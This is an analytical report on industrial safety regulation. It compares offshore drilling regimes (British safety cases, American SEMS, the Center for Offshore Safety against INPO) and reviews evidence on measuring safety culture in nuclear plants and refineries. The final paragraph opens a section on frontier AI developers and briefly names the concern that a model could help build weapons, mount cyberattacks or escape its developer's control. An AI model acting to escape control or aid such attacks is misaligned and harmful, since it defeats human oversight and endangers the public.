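The rate of losses of control during drilling is only about 15 per cent higher in the Gulf than in the North Sea. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, since the rates imply about 109 losses of control in the Gulf and 41 in the North Sea. If North Sea drilling had been twice as safe, this many wells would probably have been enough to show it. During production the Gulf's rate is double the North Sea's, but the North Sea rate is based on only about three events. The bureau counted more than 13,000 North Sea wells, so its data probably go back to before Britain changed its rules, which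 would make the comparison a weaker test of the new law.

Evidence on kicks, the early inflows that can lead to a blowout, is more favourable to Norway. Holand and Kleiner, in *Comparison between Kick Occurrences in the Gulf of Mexico and Offshore Norway*, found significantly more kicks per well in the Gulf from 2009 to 2015. They assumed that Norway slightly under-reported its kicks and that the American records included some duplicates. They considered both natural causes, such as differences in the rock, and human ones. But they justified the comparison on the grounds that the two countries had similar regulatory regimes. If so, the difference in kicks is hardly evidence for one type of law over another.

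### The British evaluation of 1995

HSE, Britain's regulator, examined its own reform in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), two years after the regulations took effect. The report drew on five studies. Aberdeen University carried out three, partly so that companies would speak frankly, and HSE staff did the other two from the agency's own records.

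The university's researchers interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies and found wide support for safety cases. Nine of the 21 operators and rig owners said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. Many managers complained of paperwork, and some feared that newer regulations were bringing back prescriptive rules.

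The second study estimated the industry's spending on safety cases at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Companies could quantify only small savings so far, although all of them reported other benefits. The HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion, but over 15 years.

For the third study, 1,102 offshore workers filled in questionnaires, mostly at heliports. Seventy-two per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks, and only eight people felt less confident. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the HSE to the company, which is close to the opposite of what Cullen intended. Nineteen per cent of the workers' safety representatives did not know that managers had to consult them.

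The HSE's assessment records are the best evidence that the system changed something. By March 1995 its specialists had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before the HSE would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. As a result, companies fitted new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes. In a sample of these problems, about 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent risk analysis and only 15 per cent management, where Cullen had found the worst faults at Piper Alpha.

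The last study used companies' own risk calculations for 13 installations. The companies expected a total of four deaths a year before the improvements listed in their safety cases and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70 per cent, most of it on three old platforms. These are predictions, partly about work still to be done, and the HSE said that the regulations were probably not the only cause. None of the five studies compared British installations with similar ones under different rules.

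### Neglected platforms and gas leaks

Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected almost 100 offshore installations to see how well companies were maintaining them. According to the HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors, two of them specialists, scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green for compliance.

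Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* reported that more than half of the equipment inspected was in poor condition and that some repair backlogs were "unacceptable". SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance and criticism of senior managers for giving the work too low a priority. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* adds that many in the industry did not properly understand how barriers control major hazards, which a safety case is supposed to explain.

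The HSE began these inspections more than ten years after the regulations took effect, so the neglected platforms should all have had accepted safety cases. The inspections also took place while European death rates were a quarter of American ones. A feature by Offshore Technology quotes a plausible explanation, that companies had concentrated on hazards such as falls on stairs and given too little attention to large accidents. BP's managers made the same mistake at Texas City, under American law.

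The inspections also count in the system's favour, because the regulator looked for neglect and published its findings. A follow-up in 2009 found good progress but also a need for more work. Paterson concludes that the safety case approach was basically sound but needed improving. He was responding to the American law professor Rena Steinzor, who had suggested that BP's familiarity with British safety cases contributed to its attitude to risk at Macondo.

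Oil and gas leaks are a more direct sign of danger than deaths, because any large leak can become a fire like Piper Alpha's. The HSE investigated every reported leak in 2000 and 2001 to learn how to reduce them. Norway publishes fuller statistics than Britain. According to Vinnem, events that could have led to a major accident fell clearly in Norwegian waters between 2005 and 2013, then stayed at around three a month until 2021. Leaks and well incidents made up at least half of these events every year. Norway had adopted goal-setting law long before 2005, so a change in the type of law cannot easily explain the fall, and the law did not keep the numbers falling after 2013.

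### The Montara blowout

In 2009 the cement seal failed at Montara, an Australian well in the Timor Sea, and the well leaked for about ten weeks. Holand puts the spill at 29,600 barrels, less than 1 per cent of the Macondo spill. Australian law set goals, as British law did, and the operator, PTTEP Australasia, needed a regulator's approval for its drilling plans.

The operator had not tested the cement properly and had installed only one of the two pressure-holding caps meant as a further barrier. The government's inquiry found that these faults came from the company's poor systems and a lack of basic competence among key staff.

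The inquiry also blamed the regulator, the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, for approving the drilling programme and doing too little to discover the operator's poor practices. It still favoured goal-setting, but concluded that Australia had moved too far from detailed rules and needed minimum standards for some parts of a well.

At both Montara and Macondo, the cement failed, the operator misjudged its barriers and an official approved a weak plan. Montara happened under goal-setting law and Macondo under mostly detailed rules, so neither type of law makes up for a regulator that cannot or will not challenge a company's engineers. Nobody died at Montara, so the accident did not raise Australia's death rate. A gas blowout under Norway's Snorre A platform in 2004 also killed nobody, so it did not raise the European rate in the Commission's comparison.

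### The charge that companies exploit vague goals

Charles Woolfson, a specialist in regulation at the University of Glasgow, thought companies liked goal-setting because it let them decide how safe to be. Writing in the mid-1990s, he said the oil industry had in effect vetoed successive sets of regulations and resisted any specific target as "old-fashioned" and "prescriptive". He and his colleagues had obtained confidential correspondence in which officials and the operators' association worked together on a list of rules to cut. He cited Piper Bravo, Piper Alpha's replacement, as an example of weak enforcement. Inspectors found serious maintenance failures there, some nearly a year old, and asked the owners for a written reply within 28 days.

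In 1995 the HSE reported the managers' fear of a return to prescription, which is consistent with part of Woolfson's account. His other main charge was that companies were "massaging" injury statistics to avoid interference. He said he had evidence of this but did not present it in the article. He also said that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha. If so, the reform had not made everyday work safer, though it may still have made another Piper Alpha less likely. Much of his complaint was about the government's wish to cut regulation of every kind.

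In 2018 two British safety consultants, Thompson and Taylor, made almost the opposite complaint, that the law had come to demand too much. The safety case regulations had grown from 17 to 41, and safety cases often ran to 800 pages or more. They had to include information on matters such as room temperature and washbasins, which have little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor thought a document meant to make a company question its own design had become a "tick box" exercise, which was "at worst dangerous".

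They describe this as a growing perception and offer no measurements. They accept that writing a safety case during design reduces the risk of a major accident, and they do not want to abolish the system. They suggest keeping a full version for the regulator and writing a shorter one that workers would actually read. This might have helped the workers in the 1995 survey who misunderstood what a safety case was.

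Defenders reply that a company thinks harder when it knows an expert will question its reasoning. The HSE made this argument in 1995 to sceptics who objected to the amount of paperwork, and quoted a manager who said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". The trade association OGUK (2012) wrote that the regulations had "undoubtedly transformed" how companies managed hazards, though it had an interest in defending a system its members had already paid for. The benefit defenders describe comes from preparing and defending the safety case, so it is likely to be greatest while engineers are still designing an installation, and to fade if later updates become routine.

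### Why the two labels mislead

The National Academies' 2018 committee thought that the usual labels, "prescriptive" and "performance-based" (an American term for goal-setting), hide important differences between rules. It classified rules by whether they require a means, something the company must do, or an end, a result it must achieve. It also separated "micro" rules, which cover one part of the hazard, from "macro" rules, which cover the hazard as a whole. Offshore law has examples of all four combinations.

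| | Requires a means | Requires an end |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Take the blowout preventer apart every three to five years | Have a blowout preventer that can seal the well against the highest expected pressure |
| Macro | Write and follow a safety case, or run a SEMS | Pay for the damage from a spill |

The duty to write a safety case is a macro-means rule, although people usually call it goal-setting. It requires a company to analyse its hazards and defend its choices, not to meet an accident rate that an inspector could measure. A company can therefore do the required analysis without making the platform safer, which helps to explain the tick-box complaint. Liability is the closest thing to a true macro-end rule, but it applies only after the damage.

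Countries also mix these types of rule. Britain has detailed regulations on fires and wells alongside safety cases, and the United States has SEMS alongside its detailed rules. Comparing American and European waters therefore means comparing two mixtures, enforced by regulators with different skills and budgets. The committee did not try to judge which country's system worked better. It advised governments to consider the industry, the regulator's resources and competence, and the wider legal setting when choosing rules. A regulator with few specialists may do better with detailed rules on valves than with safety cases it cannot assess.

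### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers would need to count leaks, kicks and losses of well control instead of deaths, and define them the same way everywhere. Even one country's figures can be hard to compare over time. BSEE's *Loss of Well Control* (2012) warns that the American criteria for reporting these events changed in July 2006. Short periods also mislead because the counts vary from year to year. American operators reported nine losses of well control in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021.

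If one type of law halved the rate of lost wells during drilling, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 14,000 wells in each region, roughly the number in the bureau's North Sea data. They would need about 240,000 wells in each region to show that the actual gap, 3.45 against 2.99, was not due to chance. A modest benefit from goal-setting may therefore never show up in blowout statistics.

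The best opportunity for a test came after Macondo, when a 2013 European Union directive required safety cases throughout offshore Europe. Researchers could compare leaks before and after the change in countries that were new to safety cases, using Britain, which already had them, to account for improvements that were happening anyway. They would also need records of how often inspectors visited and how many safety cases they sent back, because a strict regulator might reduce leaks under either goal-setting or detailed rules.

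## Can INPO be copied? The offshore industry's attempt

In January 2011, after the Macondo blowout, the National Commission on the spill urged oil companies to found an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. The industry's main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute (API), created the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center is the closest thing to an experiment on whether peer policing can work outside nuclear power, but it is a rough one, because the Center lacks several of INPO's features and nobody can say for certain which of them mattered.

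### The Commission's proposal

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the Commission argued that oil companies were in a similar position to nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, because one company's accident had hurt the whole industry. It said BP's spending on the spill showed that the industry could afford a body like INPO. Government inspectors could not do the job alone, because agencies cannot match oil companies' salaries and exploration rigs move between several sites a year.

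The government also had a way to make companies take part. The oil under federal waters belongs to the public, so the Interior Department sets the terms for drilling. The Commission recommended that companies taking on new or transferred leases be required to join the institute or agree to audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023).

The Commission also saw reasons not to copy INPO exactly. American reactors stood on a limited number of fixed sites and used a few known designs. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the Commission that his industry kept moving to new places and adopting new technology. Offshore companies ranged from global corporations to small independents. Executives wanted assurances that cooperating with competitors on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator,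 warned that companies might be reluctant to share confidential technology with one another.

The variety of companies is a fairly weak objection, because nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before 1979. Trade secrets are a more serious problem, since an engineer from Shell who inspected a BP rig might learn something that helped Shell win the next lease. The Commission thought the institute could protect such information. It also thought the institute could start with the riskiest wells, because there were about as many exploration rigs in federal waters as nuclear sites.

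### The lobby that wrote the standards

API had two conflicting roles. Its technical experts wrote the industry's safety standards, many of which the Interior Department turned into regulations. It was also the industry's principal lobbyist, and the Commission found that it regularly resisted rules that would make drilling safer but more expensive.

Industry officials told the Commission that the lobbying had damaged the standards. One said that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, rather than best practice. Because the regulator relied on API's work, the weak standards also weakened the law.

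API had also spent years opposing the old regulator's plan to make SEMS, a management programme, compulsory. It preferred voluntary practices, although many companies operating in the Gulf already used similar systems in the North Sea and Canada. The Commission concluded that the new institute had to be separate from API.

The Commission's own examples suggest that separation may not be necessary. After the Bhopal chemical leak in 1984, chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a safety programme they run through their national associations. The American Chemistry Council can expel companies that do not comply. The Commission cited an analysis that credited the programme's success mainly to executives of leading firms, who put pressure on lagging firms at industry meetings.

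### How SEMS works

The Interior Department made SEMS compulsory in 2010. The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires every offshore operator to run a programme with 17 elements, including hazard analysis, training, maintenance and incident investigation. Anyone on board must be able to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.

One element requires a company to review the effect on safety before it changes its equipment, operating procedures or staff. This would have applied directly to Macondo, where BP's own system had not required such a review for the temporary abandonment procedure.

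SEMS is weaker than a British safety case, because the regulator does not have to accept the programme before work starts. The rule's stated goal is for a SEMS programme to promote safety by "ensuring all personnel aboard a facility are complying with" the company's own policies and procedures. A company could take that to mean that obedience is enough, although elsewhere the rule makes managers responsible for continued improvement.

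An outside firm must audit the programme within two years of its start and every three years after that. The operator must send the audit plan to the regulator, BSEE, at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change which facilities are audited. The head of the audit team must have no connection with the operator, though other members may be the operator's own staff. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator must send BSEE the findings and a plan to correct any faults. BSEE can order further audits, impose fines or start proceedings to disqualify the operator.

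API gained a formal place in enforcing the SEMS rule, which it had opposed. It wrote Recommended Practice 75, the standard on which SEMS is based. Its Center for Offshore Safety wrote documents that the rule uses to set requirements for audits and auditors, and the Center also accredits the audit firms. BSEE's *Information to Lessees (ITL) and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2015) recognised the Center as an accreditation body, and Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* reported that no other body then had the same approval. However, BSEE can audit the Center's accreditation work and approve other bodies.

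### How the Center differs from INPO

Companies can earn a SEMS certificate from the Center by undergoing an audit and making any necessary corrections (API, 2023). The Center also collects incident data, offers training and shares lessons. The table compares these arrangements with INPO's.

| Feature | INPO | Offshore industry |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company running a commercial reactor | Voluntary, and many companies have not joined |
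| Inspectors | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | An accredited firm, sometimes with the operator's own staff |
| Result | A grade from 1 to 5 | A list of faults to correct, and a certificate for companies that seek one |
| Peer pressure | Chief executives hear every site's grade | The Center's performance reports do not name the companies responsible for incidents |
| Insurance | Good grades lower premiums | The SEMS rule makes no link to insurance |
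| Regulator | Can read reports at the plant, but not base action on them | Receives every SEMS audit report and can act on it |

The most important difference is who inspects. Engineers on loan to INPO inspect other utilities' plants and take home what they learn. Offshore, a professional audit firm inspects, so a rival's engineers learn much less. A certificate also cannot distinguish an excellent company from an adequate one, or show a chief executive that his company came last.

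The offshore arrangement is stronger in one respect, because the regulator receives the results. INPO's defenders would expect this to make people less frank, and some evidence supports them. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) found that most offshore companies seemed reluctant to share information that might be used against them in court. BSEE therefore relies on a federal statistical agency to collect confidential incident reports through a system called SafeOCS. Because the agency does not tell BSEE which company sent a voluntary report, BSEE cannot discuss the problem with that company.

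### The verdicts of 2012 and 2016

A National Academies committee had warned in 2012 that SEMS could become a compliance exercise. It thought audits alone would not improve safety, and that a truly independent audit by a company's own staff might work better than one by outsiders. It also advised against pass-or-fail audits. BSEE chose outside auditors in 2013 but allowed the operator's staff to join the team.

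In April 2016 the US Chemical Safety Board completed its investigation of Macondo and found much of what the committee had feared. Many companies complied only on paper, with a SEMS programme that they did not use to manage their risks. BSEE relied on outside auditors instead of using its power to inspect the programmes itself. The rule did not require companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and it required investigators to examine an incident's immediate causes but not management failures. Companies' safety indicators still mostly measured personal safety.

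BSEE had required accredited auditors only since June 2015, so few companies could have completed a full cycle of audits with them by the time the Board judged the system. But more audits would not have resolved the Board's complaint that the rule let a company meet every requirement without showing that it had reduced the danger.

A month later another committee, in the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), proposed separating the Center from API and requiring every organization working offshore to join. The requirement would have covered about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf. The committee noted that these companies had different economic interests and that no single association represented them all on safety.

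The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), "We'd love for everybody to be a member." He added that non-member companies could use the Center's tools and techniques. This is a fair defence of the Center's technical work, but a company can download a guide without letting anyone check whether it follows the guide.

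API, which lobbies for the industry, kept control of the Center. In May 2020 it announced Williams's successor together with a new vice-president for upstream policy, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *API names vice-president of upstream, new COS director* (2020). The new director, Russell Holmes, had been the Coast Guard's lead offshore regulator, as he told senators in his *Testimony of Russell Holmes* (2021).

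### What had improved by 2023

The National Academies reviewed the reforms in 2023 and found progress. Companies had set up businesses able to cap a deepwater blowout, API had updated more than 250 standards and documents, and training in well control had improved. Operators had also permanently closed more than 1,800 old wells in shallow water. Companies producing 92 per cent of the oil and gas in federal waters were voluntarily reporting incidents to SafeOCS, though reaching that share had taken more than a decade.

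The committee could not show how much safer drilling had become. Serious events were rare and their number varied widely from year to year, and the voluntary reports did not yet give rates per hour worked. Using its own judgement, the committee rated the industry's safety culture between "concerning" and "neutral". A few companies did well, but many were hardly engaged. It also found that BSEE had promoted safety culture from 2012 to 2016 but had not obviously focused on it since.

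Contractors were another gap, because they do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore but BSEE can require a SEMS programme only from operators. US rules require operators to check their contractors' skills and safety practices, whereas North Sea regulators can also deal with contractors directly.

SEMS audits have a similar weakness. When an audit finds a fault, the operator must plan a correction, but the plan need not address the root cause. An operator could replace a corroded valve after every audit without asking why its maintenance staff keep missing corrosion.

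The committee's list of remaining gaps includes the Center's incomplete membership but not its ties to API. One committee member, Charlie Williams, had retired as the Center's director in 2020 and was still its consultant. The National Academies declared his conflict of interest and said the committee needed someone with current experience of industry-led changes in drilling. His role does not show that he influenced the list, but because of it, the omission of the API ties carries less weight than the 2016 recommendation.

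### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

The Center's members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in 2024, a figure the blog Bud's Offshore Energy confirmed from BSEE's records. The blog credits the Center with strengthening companies' SEMS programmes and spreading good practice. But Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024, and several other Gulf operators are not members. Only two drilling contractors belong, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, does not.

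The gaps affect the Center's figures. From 2020 to 2024 it recorded three of the 12 deaths that BSEE classed as occupational. If members' workers had died at the same rate as everyone else's, members would have had about nine of those deaths, since they did 78 per cent of the work. Members may be safer, and four of the deaths the Center did not record came from one helicopter crash on a non-member's platform. But the blog also found that the Center had left out a death in 2024 during work for one of its own members.

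SEMS has changed slowly. API published a new edition of Recommended Practice 75 in 2019, but six years later BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed adopting it as a proposal, along with new audit requirements and cybersecurity rules. The agenda also included a plan to make future offshore rules expire after five years unless the department renews them, which could apply to a revised SEMS rule.

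The regulator behind SEMS is changing too. The Interior Department merged its offshore leasing and safety bureaus in July 2026 but kept SEMS in force. It gave the new agency's director nine months to settle the structure and a year to report on improvements to inspections. A document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee raises doubts about whether the merger preserves the "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. If it does not, the offshore industry's safety regulator will be part of the agency that grants its leases, just as its safety body is part of its lobby group.

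### Which missing condition mattered most?

API's control of the Center probably did some harm, because a lobby has little reason to tell its members which of them are dangerous. But it does not explain enough, since INPO's board also consists mostly of executives whose plants it inspects, and they still accepted grades. The variety of offshore companies does not explain enough either, because the large deepwater operators could have inspected and graded one another without waiting for the small ones.

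The best explanation for the difference is that an outside party, the nuclear utilities' joint insurer, can make them accept peer inspection. According to the Commission, the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of a utility that dropped out of INPO. The Interior Department had similar power over offshore leases. It used its authority to impose SEMS, but its rule, as still in force in August 2026, expressly says that companies need not join the Center. A company with a poor record can therefore stay outside, and a member has little reason to accept a harsher inspection than its competitors face.

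This also makes API's control more important, because the government could hardly order companies to join a body that belongs to a lobby. A separate institute was probably necessary before membership could become compulsory, and the 2016 committee recommended the two changes together.

If membership had been compulsory, seventy-five operators, many of them unwilling, might have voted for easy standards, as API's members apparently had. Peach Bottom shows that a utility can belong to INPO, receive its lowest grade and keep running until the regulator steps in. Because nobody has measured the offshore industry's risk of disaster, nobody can show that a true copy of INPO would have prevented more accidents than the Center has. The Interior Department could still find out how companies respond to compulsory peer inspection by requiring it in new leases.

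## Can safety culture be measured before an accident?

Inspectors, whether regulators or engineers from rival companies, need to recognise a bad safety culture before an accident if they are to correct it in time. Otherwise INSAG's view that culture decides how safe a plant is can only help explain disasters after they happen. Companies and regulators have looked for signs in injury rates, counts of small leaks and near misses, overdue maintenance, staff surveys and grades from peers. They need these signs because a record without disasters is very weak evidence of a good safety culture.

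### What a clean record proves

Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, at the first and 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent, at the second. If an inspector initially thinks a refinery is equally likely to be either kind, ten years without a disaster should lower the estimated chance that it is the dangerous kind only from 50 to 48 per cent (0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.990)). It would take about 330 years without a disaster to make the safer kind 20 times as likely as the dangerous one.

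Because disasters are rare, it is also hard to test any other measure. Suppose a questionnaire could sort 100 refineries perfectly into 50 dangerous ones and 50 safer ones. In any year, 99 per cent of the refineries it flagged would have no disaster, so their managers might well think the warning was a false alarm. The dangerous group would have about one disaster every two years, and the safer group about one every 20 years. It would therefore take about a decade to show that even a perfect questionnaire worked. Researchers instead test their measures against more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and have to assume that these are related to disasters.

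### Injuries, leaks and late repairs

Injuries are common enough to count, but they are a poor guide to large accidents. The Baker Panel found that BP's injury rates did not predict its process safety performance (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011, *The impact of the BP baker report*). Good process safety can also reduce injuries, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, but reducing injuries does not necessarily improve process safety.

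After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked API and the steelworkers' union to develop better indicators. In 2010, API published Recommended Practice 754, a standard for refineries and petrochemical plants that sorts warning signs into four tiers.

| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that kills someone |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak or fire |
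| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tank filled past its safe limit |
| 4 | Operating discipline | Overdue inspections and repairs |

Texas City had such evidence before the explosion, including more than 80 leaks in two years and a tower that operators routinely overfilled. But only Tiers 1 and 2 of the standard are intended for public reporting, so outsiders seldom see the earliest warnings. Companies using the standard also calculate the rate of serious releases per 200,000 hours worked, as they do for injuries, so a refinery could lower its rate by bringing in more contractors, even if it prevented no leaks.

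A rise in reported near misses may mean that the plant has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to report them. Overdue maintenance is easier to interpret. Anyone with the records could have seen that the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer was about five years late for its major inspection. But a maintenance backlog leaves out necessary work that nobody has scheduled.

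### The survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew

Transocean asked reviewers to study its safety management and culture. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that they questioned hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs, and surveyed the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, five weeks before the explosion. They found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Yet 46 per cent of those who answered thought some of their colleagues feared punishment for reporting danger, and 15 per cent thought the rig sometimes had too few people to work safely.

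Both results could be accurate, since a rig can be better than its peers and still have a crew that keeps quiet. The Commission gives no matching figures for the other three rigs, so fear of reprisals may have been just as common there.

The reviewers also wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". Crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. A questionnaire cannot reveal a danger that no respondent has noticed. On 20 April the men who explained away the failed pressure test seem to have believed their explanation, so a greater willingness to report danger might not have helped. The survey also covered only Transocean's staff and left out BP's engineers, who planned the well.

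### Culture surveys at American nuclear plants

The best evidence on whether safety culture surveys predict performance comes from nuclear power. In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*) emailed a questionnaire to about 100 randomly chosen people at almost every American plant. They received 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites. Respondents rated 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 of the statements, averaged the scores for each site, and compared the averages with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

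A correlation of 0 means no consistent link between two measures, while −1 would mean that trouble fell in exact proportion as survey scores rose. The asterisks mark correlations that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Sign of trouble | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
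| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations passed this test, where about one would be expected by chance. The surveys therefore picked up something real, but the link was modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the survey scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in plants' shutdown rates in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2011.

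The injury rate was the only measure that did not correlate significantly with safety culture in either year, which fits BP's experience. But its 2011 correlation only just missed significance and was nearly as large as the one for shutdowns, so the result is weak evidence that injuries and culture are unrelated.

Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot show whether culture caused the performance. A bad year may also make staff think less of their plant. Some results also varied by year. Plants whose staff rated their training highly had fewer shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the correlation had almost vanished a year later (−0.09). Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owns the survey data. No plant had a meltdown, so the study cannot show whether a low score predicts one.

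Who answers a survey also affects the result. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always rate the culture higher than the people doing the work. Respondents may also be rating different things. When US Department of Energy assessors asked "What does safety culture mean to you?", the great majority of answers concerned worker safety (DOE, 2020).

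Surveys at a single company are harder to interpret. A study reprinted in *Interpretive Guide* (King and Hammond, 2023) covers a contractor that manages 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State. The researchers surveyed the workforce in 2017 and 2020 and compared the answers with 29 company indicators, because accidents and near misses were too rare to use. Survey scores improved in several areas, and the average age of safety concerns awaiting evaluation fell from 112 days to 68, but the backlog of open problem reports hardly changed. With only two surveys, anything else that changed over those three years would also appear to be correlated with safety culture.

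Comparing safety culture across companies would help, but few have tried. Two years after the Baker Panel published its questionnaire for anyone to use, Rodríguez and colleagues surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Most of those who had read the panel's report thought at least three-quarters of its findings applied to other plants, but few organizations had given the questionnaire to their staff.

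### What inspectors' findings predict

In 2004 the NRC's commissioners told their staff not to survey plant workers. Inspectors instead label each fault they find with its main cultural cause, if it has one. For example, if a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may label the fault a human-performance problem.

*Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) describes an NRC team's test of these labels on data from 2007 to 2021. Among plants under the lightest oversight, 42 per cent of those with 14 or more human-performance labels in a year moved to closer oversight the next year, compared with 18 per cent of the others. A high label count is a useful warning, although most plants with one did not move to closer oversight. The NRC supplied both the labels and the oversight ratings, so a strict inspector could raise both the label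 count and the level of oversight.

The NRC has struggled to act on the warning. It used to raise a formal concern after as few as four findings with the same label in a year, but a 2014 review found no correlation between these concerns and plants' performance. In 2015 it raised the threshold to 20 human-performance findings, or a persistent pattern of at least six with the same label. Minor findings then fell by almost 75 per cent by 2020, largely because the NRC had changed how it screened them. By the 2023 review, no plant had reached the new thresholds for human performance or for failing to fix known problems. McKenna recommended letting inspectors examine a plant's culture earlier. The team concluded that the NRC's oversight of culture worked better after a plant had declined than before.

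### Silbey's objection

People hoped to manage culture before any of these studies were done. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, quotes a 1989 paper on what makes a good safety culture and how managers could "change and improve existing safety cultures". Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this hope rests on a misunderstanding of culture. She argues in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that culture emerges from what people do together, including their conflicts, and that managers cannot use it as a tool to prevent accidents.

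Her first objection is to who gets surveyed. Researchers who want to measure culture usually ask individuals about their attitudes, often the workers with the least authority. BP also focused on workers after Texas City, when it named worker fatigue as a root cause. The Baker Panel traced the fatigue to managers who relied on overtime instead of hiring more people.

Silbey also thinks that talk of a shared culture hides conflicts of interest. She cites Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, which found that rivalry within and between the armed services helped keep near misses secret. A survey average would hide such a conflict. She also argues that safety culture became popular as governments dismantled older systems of regulation and shared insurance, and that it moves responsibility back to individuals. She counted 570 references to the term in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between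 2000 and 2007. The timing fits her argument but does not show that one trend caused the other, and she does not claim that it did.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) make the related criticism that studying only the part of culture that concerns safety could lose the rigour of the original concept.

The nuclear survey partly supports Silbey. Almost everyone agreed strongly with statements about their own responsibility for safety, and those answers had little relation to plant performance. Answers about management's commitment were more informative. But a site's average scores did give some indication of its performance, which counts against her more general scepticism.

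### When a measure affects people's pay

Any measure becomes less reliable when people gain from a good result. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count of near misses can lower it by making the plant safer or by discouraging reports, and discouraging reports is easier. Staff can mark overdue repairs as finished without doing them, and workers may praise their plant's culture if they think a poor score will bring more inspections. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how incentives can turn risk management into an end in itself.

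Peer grades are harder to manipulate because the inspectors see the plant for themselves. INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade long before the NRC shut the plant. But because the grades are secret, outsiders cannot check how often plants with good or bad grades later had trouble.

Managers may manipulate a measure if they are rewarded for it, but removing the reward does not solve the problem, because they may then ignore the measure. Texas City completed fewer of its process safety actions after BP stopped counting them towards bonuses.

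### How practitioners reply

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason partly anticipated Silbey's objection. He argued that national cultures arise largely from shared values, but organizational cultures arise mainly from shared practices. Managers can change practices without first changing what everyone believes. For instance, they can decide who reads a fault report and how soon somebody has to answer it, and an inspector can check whether this happens.

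The NRC follows a similar approach when it assesses a plant's culture itself. Its procedure treats policies, programmes and processes as the visible evidence of an organization's values. The nuclear industry's guideline, as the NRC describes it, combines performance trends, inspections, surveys, audits and employees' concerns to give "an early indication of potential problems". It would be harder to manipulate all of these than any one of them. But the guideline makes the plant's leaders mainly responsible for judging the evidence, and managers usually rate the culture more highly than their workers do. The NRC and the industry's evaluators provide an outside check.

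An outside check is useful only if someone acts on the result. The manager of the Texas City refinery accepted his consultants' findings before the explosion, but that did not prevent it.

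## How frontier AI developers stand between compliance and safety

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They and their critics worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a huge cyberattack or escape its developer's control. No accident of that kind has yet killed large numbers of people, so nobody can study these companies as investigators studied BP after Texas City. But the companies must already comply with rules, outsiders have graded their safety plans, and three events in 2026 tested their conduct.

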